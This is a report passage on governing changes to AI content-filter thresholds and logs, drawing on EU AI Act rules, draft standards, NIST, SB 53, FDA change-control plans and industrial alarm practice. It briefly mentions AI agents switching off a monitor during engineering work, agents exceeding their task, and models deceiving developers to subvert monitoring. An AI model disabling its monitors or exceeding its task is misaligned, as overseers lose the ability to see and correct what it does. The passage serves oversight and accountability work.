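On May 22, 2026, the White House's budget office changed the logging rules for US federal agencies. Its memorandum M-26-14 requires them to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for 12, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. The office's 2021 memorandum, which this one replaced, set 12 months of active storage and 18 months of cheaper "cold" storage for priority logs. The office acknowledged that unlimited collection is neither affordable nor workable. It made the change publicly, so anyone investigating a federal system can find the old and new retention periods, the date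 of the change and the reason for it.

The accompanying guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) includes a checklist item on whether an agency can detect when its logging has degraded, as Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) reports. To answer accurately, an agency would need something like the comparison of independent lists that would have exposed unmonitored runs at OpenAI. CISA also wants agencies to treat AI outputs as derived data, not as the authoritative record of an event. For a content filter, this would mean treating the conversation, not the classifier's score, as the record. An operator that kept only the scores could not run a corrected classifier over its old traffic.

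### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on logs and modifications apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, education, credit decisions and policing, as well as AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the logs are meant to reveal risks and significant modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and help the organisation using the system (the deployer) oversee it.

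Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months of logs would have roughly covered Facebook's demotion fault, which engineers noticed in October 2021 and fixed the following March. Thirty days of logs, the period for which Anthropic stored Fable 5 traffic, would have covered only a small part of it.

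None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Unlike PCI DSS, Article 12 doesn't expressly require a system to log when someone switches off part of its logging. Article 19 doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only logs the system has generated. An operator that switched off records needed for Article 12's purposes would probably breach the article, but this is an inference from those purposes.

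Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, changing a threshold requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, if the change is a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

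A hypothetical system ranks job applicants and sends possibly discriminatory rankings to a human reviewer. In its initial assessment, the provider states that its monitor catches 90% of such rankings at a threshold of 0.5, and that staff may later set the threshold anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. The Act doesn't mention thresholds, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Change | Planned in the assessment? | Effect on compliance | Likely result |
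|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold to 0.54 | Yes | Already assessed | No new assessment |
| Threshold to 0.56, catch rate 89% | No | Probably none | No new assessment |
| Threshold to 0.80, catch rate 60% | No | Serious, if human oversight relied on the 90% | New assessment |
| No more logs of unflagged rankings | No | Probably serious, since nobody can check what the monitor missed | New assessment, or a breach of Article 12 |

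A provider has some reason to plan a very wide threshold range, such as 0.1 to 0.9, so that no later change counts as unforeseen. To justify that range honestly, it would have to show that the system still met the requirements at 0.9. Medical-device regulators have a more developed procedure for approving such changes in advance.

Providers should also record smaller changes. The Act requires their technical documentation to describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime, and their quality management system to include procedures for managing modifications. These are the Act's nearest equivalents to a change record, but the provider decides which changes are relevant. For most of the listed uses, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. The company that wants a new threshold may therefore also be the one that approves it, as it was at U.S. Bank.

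A customer that substantially modifies a hiring system also takes on the provider's duties for that system. A recruitment agency that raised the alert threshold to 0.8 because its reviewers were overloaded could therefore become responsible for the whole product's compliance.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The article doesn't prescribe any method, but providers could sensibly use the plan to commit to below-threshold sampling. If the plan counted only confirmed alerts, the data could look reassuring after the threshold was raised, for the same reason as in the million-conversation example. Gauci (2026) argues in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* that the Act requires more of providers than current techniques can deliver, since there are no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring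 AI in production.

### Why most chat filters fall outside

A general-purpose chatbot is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and adding a content filter doesn't change that. Azure's filter, Grok's system prompt and Fable 5's classifiers therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules in ordinary use. But if a company built one of these models into a product for screening job applicants or marking exams, the filter would be part of a high-risk system, and whoever sold that system would need to know when the filter's supplier had changed it. Donoher could not get that information from Microsoft's support forum. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments apply separately to very large platforms.

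Developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties under the AI Act since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

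The chapter lists filtering and monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs among the possible safeguards. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. If it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, it must update the report and include a changelog. The code does not mention thresholds in this context. But if the explanation relied on a filter that caught 90% of requests for help with biological weapons, raising the threshold until the filter caught only 60% would probably require an update, while a fall to 89% probably would not.

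This is a more promising rule for chat filters than anything in the high-risk chapter. Anthropic's August rewrite of its biology rules might qualify, depending largely on how many more harmful requests the new filter misses, but Anthropic did not publish that figure. The report goes to a regulator, so customers and researchers may learn little from it. The code concentrates on large-scale dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It is much less likely to cover a line in Grok's prompt about Musk's critics or a weak limit on undressing people in photographs.

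### Draft standards for AI logs

Two technical standards are meant to explain what Article 12 of the AI Act requires in practice. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the public draft of ISO/IEC 24970, sets general requirements for AI logs worldwide. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the European draft prEN 18229-1, refers to the international standard and adds requirements tied to the Act.

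When *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described the two standards in June, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had only just gone out to national standards bodies for comment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry for Germany's planned adoption of ISO/IEC 24970, still lists the European version as a final draft. A standards catalogue gives expected European publication dates of May 30, 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and June 14, 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Until then, the drafts have no legal force and their wording may change.

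The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires a system's technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which ones the system logs. The documentation must also recommend how often and how broadly to log, justify any limits due to storage or privacy, and specify what happens when the log's memory fills up. A provider that cut its logging in half to save storage would have to justify that limit in the documentation. However, documentation of the current criteria can be accurate without showing that they were broader last month or who narrowed them.

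The draft recognises that logging settings have to change, and a clause on design gives the example of recording more frequently during a cyberattack. According to the introduction, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and it is often unclear whether AI systems can adapt their own logging or a person has to do it. OpenAI's agents have since switched off a monitor during ordinary engineering work, so allowing an AI system to reconfigure its own log without outside approval seems unwise. Another clause covers monitoring the logging component itself for anomalies, which might reveal such a change.

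The draft includes conditional logging, in which a system records an event only when it violates a threshold or policy rule. This needs particular care because the same threshold then determines both what the filter flags and what evidence is kept for checking the filter. If the chat service logged only flagged conversations, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would also leave out of the log the 4,444 conversations a day that scored in between, 450 of them harmful, so nobody could sample them later. An operator can avoid this by giving the log its own, lower threshold and recording a random share of everything below it.

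According to VDE, ISO/IEC 24970 also covers the details of errors and how the system handled them, including fallbacks and escalations. Under such a rule, the log would show a fallback that followed an error, but it might not show a deliberate one like the Codex rerouting, where nothing had technically failed. The standard leaves who can read, write or delete logs to each organisation's governance rules.

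prEN 18229-1 says less about individual settings, but its definitions could reach further. It explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version placed on the market. If the version on the market had a threshold of 0.5 and the running system has 0.8, a log without the threshold can't support that check. It seems to follow that a high-risk system should log the value of any threshold that affects its compliance, or at least a configuration version from which an auditor can look it up.

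The European draft also defines an "event" to include an expected change that fails to occur, so a server that normally sends 10,000 records an hour produces an event if it suddenly sends none. One of the draft's clauses on choosing events covers reassessing the choice continually, and another covers events that may indicate a substantial modification. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause, which could be much longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

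### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

Companies can have their AI management certified under ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023). Certification is voluntary, though customers may insist on it. The standard requires an organisation to control planned changes to its operations, review the consequences of unintended changes and act on any harmful effects. Its annex of controls includes monitoring AI systems in operation and keeping event logs at least while a system is in use.

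An organisation could meet these requirements with either a strict or a lax procedure for thresholds, because the standard doesn't name thresholds and lets the organisation exclude a control from the annex if it justifies the exclusion. An auditor mainly checks whether the organisation has a suitable process and follows it. A certificate based on U.S. Bank's minutes and validations would have been weak evidence that its alert limits were sound. An auditor would learn much more by asking for the last five threshold changes, with the catch rate before and after each.

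Certification also doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act. European standards bodies are writing a separate quality management standard for that purpose, and prEN 18229-1 refers to it.

### Obstacles reported by NIST

Stricter rules would run into practical problems. Rao and colleagues' report on monitoring deployed AI, which imposes no duties, drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants repeatedly said that they lacked standards and guidelines for monitoring. Some did not know what to measure, or what to do when a monitor found an anomaly.

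The lack of baselines is probably the most serious gap for anyone approving a threshold change. Participants wanted an agreed level of normal performance and a "deviation threshold" at which a fall in performance would trigger a review. Without these, an approver has nothing to compare a new catch rate with. Setting a baseline requires labelled examples, which Rao and colleagues report are often late, expensive or unavailable once a system is live. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 85%, an operator would need more than 300 labelled harmful examples, even if it knew the old rate exactly. Collecting that many is manageable for a common kind of abuse but difficult for a rare one.

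Incentives can also discourage monitoring, since customers may not want to pay for it and competitive pressure favours quick releases. Participants also said they struggled to monitor new features that vendors added to existing products, and to keep their documentation up to date. One asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring, given how often compliance fails. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the findings, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question.

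NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov reports that participants said conventional security monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent, and recommended recording activity in what they called the reasoning layer. OpenAI's experience in July supports this, since no monitor covered the agents' reasoning.

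Participants also wanted contracts with AI vendors to include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to preserve evidence. A customer of a hosted filter could also ask for notice whenever the provider changes the classifier. That term would bind only the provider that signed it, but a large customer could obtain it years before a regulator required it.

NIST plans to update its guidance on incident response and may also update its guidance on log management, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Mondaq notes that the log guidance has had no meaningful update in two decades. NIST also intends to write voluntary principles for cases in which highly capable agents exceed their task during training or evaluation, a description that closely fits the Hugging Face incident. The plan has no deadlines. Participants raised a conflict between preserving prompts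 and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information they contain, which the plan does not resolve.

### California's SB 53: frameworks and filter settings

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

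A framework is a policy document, and a filter setting is one of many ways to carry it out. A framework might commit a company to "use classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons". The company could raise the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 without changing that sentence, so the duty to publish would probably not apply. If the framework instead promised a catch rate of at least 85% and a new threshold reduced it to 60%, the company would be in breach unless it revised the framework and explained why. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, although precise ones would be far more useful to the public.

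On this reading, SB 53's rule on frameworks would have required Anthropic to announce its revisions to Fable 5's filters only if the company's framework specified the details that changed. The law also requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. That requirement might cover a filter change that arrives with a new model, as in September's release of Fable 5.1. A new classifier around an unchanged model probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification.

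SB 53 also prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it is implementing its framework. A company that kept advertising a strong biological filter after seriously weakening it could violate this rule, even if the framework's text hadn't changed. Someone would still have to discover the change, and the law doesn't give the public access to threshold records.

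The law requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. An agent that switches off a monitor might meet the definition, depending on whether it also deceived anyone and how dangerous the episode was, but an employee who did the same would not.

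### The duties compared

New York's Part 504 requires banks to document their detection thresholds and control changes to them. It is more explicit than any of the AI texts below. "Inferred" marks a setting or duty that the text does not name.

| Text | Legal force | Setting covered | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Mandatory for US federal agencies | Configuration settings (thresholds inferred) and logs | Review, approve and record controlled changes, with testing for many systems; justify the choice of logged events; alert staff when logging fails |
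| PCI DSS | Contractual, for systems that handle card data | Production systems (thresholds inferred) and audit logs | Document, approve and test changes; log every start, stop or pause of a log |
| M-26-14 | Mandatory for US federal agencies | Log retention | Keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for 12 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Event logs; thresholds inferred | Keep logs for at least six months; document relevant changes; reassess the system after a substantial modification |
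| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | Safeguards on the most capable models; thresholds inferred | Update the report to the AI Office if a change materially undermines it |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Voluntary, final draft | Criteria, scope and frequency of logging | Explain and justify the criteria; recommend scope and frequency |
| prEN 18229-1 | Voluntary, earlier draft | Event logs; thresholds inferred | Log enough to verify that the running system matches the version on the market |
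| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | AI operations (thresholds inferred) and event logs | Control planned changes; review unintended ones; log events during use |
| California SB 53 | Law for large frontier developers since January 2026 | Published safety framework, not individual filter settings | Publish and justify material modifications within 30 days |

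## Approving threshold changes in advance: medical devices and industrial alarms

Under the EU AI Act, a change that a provider planned in its initial assessment may not require a new assessment, but the Act contains no instructions for planning such changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to plan them for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally has to apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

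Refineries and chemical plants have separate rules for alarm limits, which staff may be tempted to loosen during a busy shift. An AI operator could borrow from these rules and those for medical devices to control changes to a content filter.

### The three parts of an FDA plan

FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on August 18, 2025, according to National Law Review. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely impact. The guidance also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The previous edition, published under the same title in 2024, describes the same three parts in detail.

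In the first part, the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make updates, whether software or people will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA recommends including only a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. That makes a threshold range as wide as 0.1 to 0.9 hard to include, because FDA has to be satisfied that the device would remain safe and effective after each change in the plan.

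The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The manufacturer must choose the pass mark in advance and keep the test data away from the people developing the model. If a change fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, it records the failure and doesn't make the change. It may retest if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. That exception could be abused, because a bad update with a 5% chance of passing one test has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

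In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. An assessment like this would have been useful to Meta before it made its simultaneous changes in January 2025.

### A threshold in an intensive care alarm

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it catches) stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. None of the six examples in the 2024 edition changes only a decision threshold, but the same kind of test would work for such a change.

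Suppose the manufacturer wants to raise the alarm threshold from a score of 0.50 to 0.55 and will accept a drop of up to three percentage points in the share of episodes caught. On recordings of 400 real episodes, the old threshold catches 360 and the new one 356, a drop of one point. Raising a threshold can only lose alarms, so the manufacturer needs to know how large the true drop could be. With 95% confidence, it is no more than about 2.5 points, which is within the margin, so the change passes. If the manufacturer had only 100 episodes and lost one of them, the true drop could be more than five points, and the change would fail.

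The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Otherwise, five changes that each lowered the catch rate by one percentage point could all pass, even though together they reduced it from 90% to 85%. AI operators could easily make this mistake by comparing each week's filter only with the previous week's.

Raising the hypothetical chat service's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would fail any reasonable test of this kind, because the catch rate falls by 30 percentage points. The FDA also reserves these plans for changes intended to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. A chat service could use such a plan for small adjustments, but a change this large needs its own review.

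### What falls outside a plan

A plan can't change the purpose FDA authorised the device for. In FDA's intensive care example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would have to apply again before advertising this, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. In other examples, a manufacturer needs a new application to let patients use a skin lesion tool designed for doctors, or to use another device on a new group of patients. Comparable changes to a content filter would be blocking conversations it previously only flagged, or applying a threshold tested on adults to a service for children.

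A planned change can also require a new application if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol. In FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the software as planned but has to use a different standard for judging the right answer, so it needs a new application. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too.

FDA's guidance isn't binding, but if a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or seek an injunction. Minor changes that don't need an application stay outside the plan, but the manufacturer still has to document them in its quality system.

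FDA also recommends telling users that the device has a plan and updating the label as changes take effect, with a summary of current performance. A version history is one way to do this. Donoher wanted similar information about Azure's filter.

### Alarm limits in industrial plants

Chemical plant operators watch alarms for pressures, temperatures and levels. When too many go off at once, raising the limits is a quick way to silence them. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, sets out how to manage such alarms. IEC 62682 is the international standard based on it.

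Under these standards, a plant keeps a master alarm database, which lists every approved alarm with details such as its limit and the expected response. Before adding an alarm, staff work out what could happen if nobody responded and how quickly someone would have to act. For example, suppose the pressure in a tank can rise by 0.1 bar a minute, a relief valve opens at 10 bar and an operator needs 15 minutes to respond. The alarm limit can't be higher than 8.5 bar. Anyone who later proposes 9 bar has to show that one of those figures has changed.

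A classifier's threshold is harder to justify than a pressure threshold of 8.5 bar because a software update can change what a score of 0.5 means. An AI operator's master list would therefore need to record the classifier's version and the catch rate measured at the approved threshold, along with the action that follows a flag and the name of the setting's owner.

A plant reviews and authorises each change to an approved limit before making it. Operators can temporarily silence a nuisance alarm, such as one from a faulty sensor, a practice known in the standards as shelving. A shelved alarm comes back automatically after a set time, even if operators forget about it. U.S. Bank's 90-day suppression of repeat alerts was far too long to give this protection. An AI operator could silence repeat alerts from one account for a day and cancel the suppression early if a much higher score arrived.

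Plants also audit their alarms by comparing the limits in the running system with the master list. Software can make the same comparison for a content filter every few minutes. The comparison should include suppressed alerts and logging settings, because a filter with the approved threshold is of little use if someone has silenced its alerts.

### A change record for the move from 0.5 to 0.8

The following record is an invented example. In it, the chat service pauses each flagged conversation until a reviewer clears it or a day passes. There are 1,000 harmful conversations a day at first, and reviewers can read 1,899 conversations a day.

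| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Threshold for pausing a conversation from 0.5 to 0.8; classifier version 14 stays in use |
| Reason | 5,895 alerts a day, about three times what reviewers can read; 4,995 harmless conversations paused |
| Alternatives | Sorting the queue by score would not help paused users; reading every alert would take three times as many reviewers |
| Owner | Head of the review team |
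| Approver | Safety engineer who does not report to the owner |
| Measured catch rate | 90% at 0.5 and 60% at 0.8, on 1,000 harmful examples |
| Measured false positive rate | 0.5% at 0.5 and 0.1% at 0.8, on 20,000 harmless examples |
| Expected harm | 300 more harmful conversations a day continue without a pause |
| Parallel run | Days 1–7: the service acts on 0.5 and only records what 0.8 would have done |
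| Small release | Days 8–14: 0.8 applies to 5% of accounts |
| Full release | Day 15, if the approver signs again |
| Sampling | 300 conversations a day from the 0.5–0.8 band during the parallel run and after full release |
| Conditions for reversal | More than 8.5% of a week's band sample is harmful, or the catch rate on the fixed test set falls below 57% |
| Expiry | Day 105: returns to 0.5 unless the approver renews it using new measurements |
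| Charts | Marks on days 8 and 15, with a break in each series where its threshold changes |

The approver should treat the measured rates as estimates. A classifier that catches 60% of 1,000 examples could plausibly have a true catch rate of about 57%. The rule from Schirmer and colleagues for limiting false alarms works only on average, over many possible sets of labelled examples, and an operator usually has only one set, which may be unrepresentative. They also give a stricter rule, which chooses a threshold λ so that

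$$P\left(R(\lambda) \le \epsilon\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here *R* is the true error rate, *ε* is the highest rate the operator will accept, and *δ* is the accepted chance that *R* exceeds *ε* because of an unlucky set of labelled examples. The operator can apply the rule to either false alarms or missed harm. The stricter rule gives a more cautious threshold and usually needs more labelled examples, but it is the better choice when one serious miss would do great harm.

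The estimated false positive rate is also uncertain, since 20 false alarms among 20,000 examples is consistent with a true rate of almost 0.15%. At that rate, the new threshold would produce about 1,450 false alerts a day instead of 999. With 600 true alerts as well, reviewers would again have more than they could read. The parallel run quickly resolves this uncertainty by counting how many live conversations score above 0.8.

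A parallel run takes little extra computing when only the threshold changes, because the service can compare each score with both the old and new thresholds. A parallel run for Anthropic's retrained biology classifier would have required running two classifiers on every request. During the run, reviewers read all 1,599 conversations a day that score above 0.8 and have time for 300 more from the band between the two thresholds. About 21 of those 300 will be harmful. After a week, the operator can estimate that the change would let about 250 to 350 more harmful conversations continue each day.

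The parallel run can't show how users will respond to a threshold that hasn't affected them yet. People who misuse the service might notice that fewer conversations are paused and try more often. In the small release, reviewers therefore read every conversation above 0.5 from the selected accounts, about 295 a day. If harm among those accounts rose by a quarter compared with the rest, the operator would probably see it within a week. The service should assign whole accounts to the new setting, since a user whose threshold varied between conversations could keep retrying until one went through.

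After full release, the band sample is the main protection in the record against a rise in harm. At 1,000 harmful conversations a day, about 7% of the band is harmful, and a weekly sample would exceed 8.5% by chance only about once in six years. If harmful conversations rose to 1,500 a day, about 10% of the band would be harmful, and the sample would almost certainly trigger the reversal condition within a week.

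But the same rise would produce 300 more alerts a day, which would take up the time reviewers had been spending on the sample. U.S. Bank dropped its sample for lack of staff. To avoid doing the same, the chat service has to reserve 300 reviews a day for the sample, even when alerts are waiting. It also needs a plan for handling the extra alerts that would return with the old threshold, or its managers will be reluctant to reverse the change.

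### Showing both settings on the same chart

During the parallel run and small release, the operator should report results for both thresholds. If the number of harmful conversations stayed at 1,000 a day for the first few days and then rose to 1,500, the daily figures would be as follows.

| True alerts a day | 1,000 harmful conversations | 1,500 harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 900 | 1,350 |
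| Threshold 0.8 | 600 | 900 |

Both rows show a 50% increase, but a chart that switched from one threshold to the other without a break would stay at 900 and hide it. The operator should therefore end the line for 0.5 and start a separate one for 0.8. It should also store the threshold and classifier version with each day's figures, so that anyone who makes a new chart later knows where to put the break.

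Sampling conversations that score between 0.5 and 0.8 lets the operator keep estimating, after the overlap ends, how many true alerts the old threshold would have produced. If reviewers confirm 900 alerts above 0.8 and estimate from the sample that about 10% of the 4,444 conversations in the band are harmful, the old threshold would have produced about 1,350 true alerts. This estimate leaves out harmful conversations that score below 0.5.

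### Reviewing closed cases under new criteria

When an operator changes its criteria, some earlier decisions may no longer be right. FDA asks manufacturers whether they will run old patient data through an updated model and tell patients if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. AI companies similarly have to decide whether to apply new criteria to accounts they have already investigated.

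In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police allegations reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's automated system had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025. OpenAI banned the account after human review but did not tell the police, because the reviewers found no credible and imminent planning. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not telling the police.

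Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter dated February 26 that the company had since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police (O'Leary 2026). The new criteria allow that someone may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account if the company discovered it under the new criteria.

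She also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests it may have changed them before the shooting. If it had applied the new criteria to its closed cases then, it might have reported the account in time for the police to investigate. This depends on when OpenAI changed the criteria and whether the first revision would have covered the case. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* notes that the company had not answered questions about the timing. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

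The minister, Evan Solomon, said Altman had agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new standards. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit, according to the news site's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. OpenAI did promise to reassess its automated detection thresholds periodically.

A company could carry out such a review by fixing the new criteria and then giving old cases to reviewers who don't know the original decisions or what happened later. Knowing that an account belonged to a killer makes its messages look much more alarming. Some of the reviewers should apply the old criteria again, because people often disagree about difficult cases. If reviewers looking at 2,000 closed cases that the company never referred would now refer 10 under the old criteria and 50 under the new criteria, the change in criteria probably accounts for about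 40. The company should begin with the most recent cases and report any continuing danger immediately.

Looser criteria also mean that the police will investigate more people who would never have hurt anyone. Serious violence is so rare that most of the additional referrals could involve such people. A review of closed cases can at least show how many people the change would affect, but it can't find people the classifier never flagged. It may also miss someone who has moved to another account, as the Tumbler Ridge suspect had. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the suspect's name became public. To find what an old detection threshold missed, a company has to run the new one on whatever conversations it still has.

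### Emergency changes

Testing takes time, and the delay can be harmful. In the two weeks before full release in the illustrative record, the old threshold pauses about 55,000 harmless conversations that the new setting would have let through and about 4,100 harmful ones that it would have missed. The delay is reasonable for a change this large, but it would be unreasonable if attackers had just published a way around the filter.

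In an emergency, an operator can let a named person on call make a change before it is approved. That person immediately records the old and new values, the time and the reason, which takes a minute or two. Someone else reviews the change within a fixed period, for example one working day, and decides whether to keep it, reverse it or send it through the normal tests. Anthropic's plan to deploy fixes for the worst jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity would fit this arrangement.

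The person on call should be able to make a filter stricter alone but need a second person's agreement to loosen it or switch off logging. A second person has to be available at any hour, because an overly strict filter can also be an emergency, for instance if it blocks people asking for help during a crisis. If nobody reviews the change on time, a looser setting should revert automatically. A stricter one should stay in place while the system alerts a senior manager, since undoing it might let an attack through again.

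An emergency fix can cause another emergency, as Cloudflare's hurried security change did in December 2025. Even a five-minute trial on 1% of traffic might have revealed the fault before it spread, if the trial had included some of the affected customers. Operators should count how often staff use the emergency route. If a third of all changes go through it, either the normal process is too slow or people are using the emergency route to avoid review.

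### Evidence that the procedures work

There is little direct evidence that any of these procedures would reduce harm from AI systems. FDA's examples are hypothetical, and its guidance doesn't compare patients' results under plans with results under separate applications. The industrial standards describe good practice but don't measure how many accidents it prevents. The analogy between a tank alarm and a chatbot filter is also limited, because users can reword a blocked request to try to get past the filter, and nothing in a tank adapts to the alarm in this way.

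Formal procedures failed at U.S. Bank and xAI. These cases support independent approval and technical enforcement, but they can't show how often such controls would have worked, because successful reviews rarely become news.

An operator with many filters could test the procedures by introducing the full change record for a randomly chosen half of them and comparing how much harm each half was missing six months later. Meanwhile, it could make small unauthorised changes in a copy of the system that doesn't affect users and measure how long staff take to notice them.
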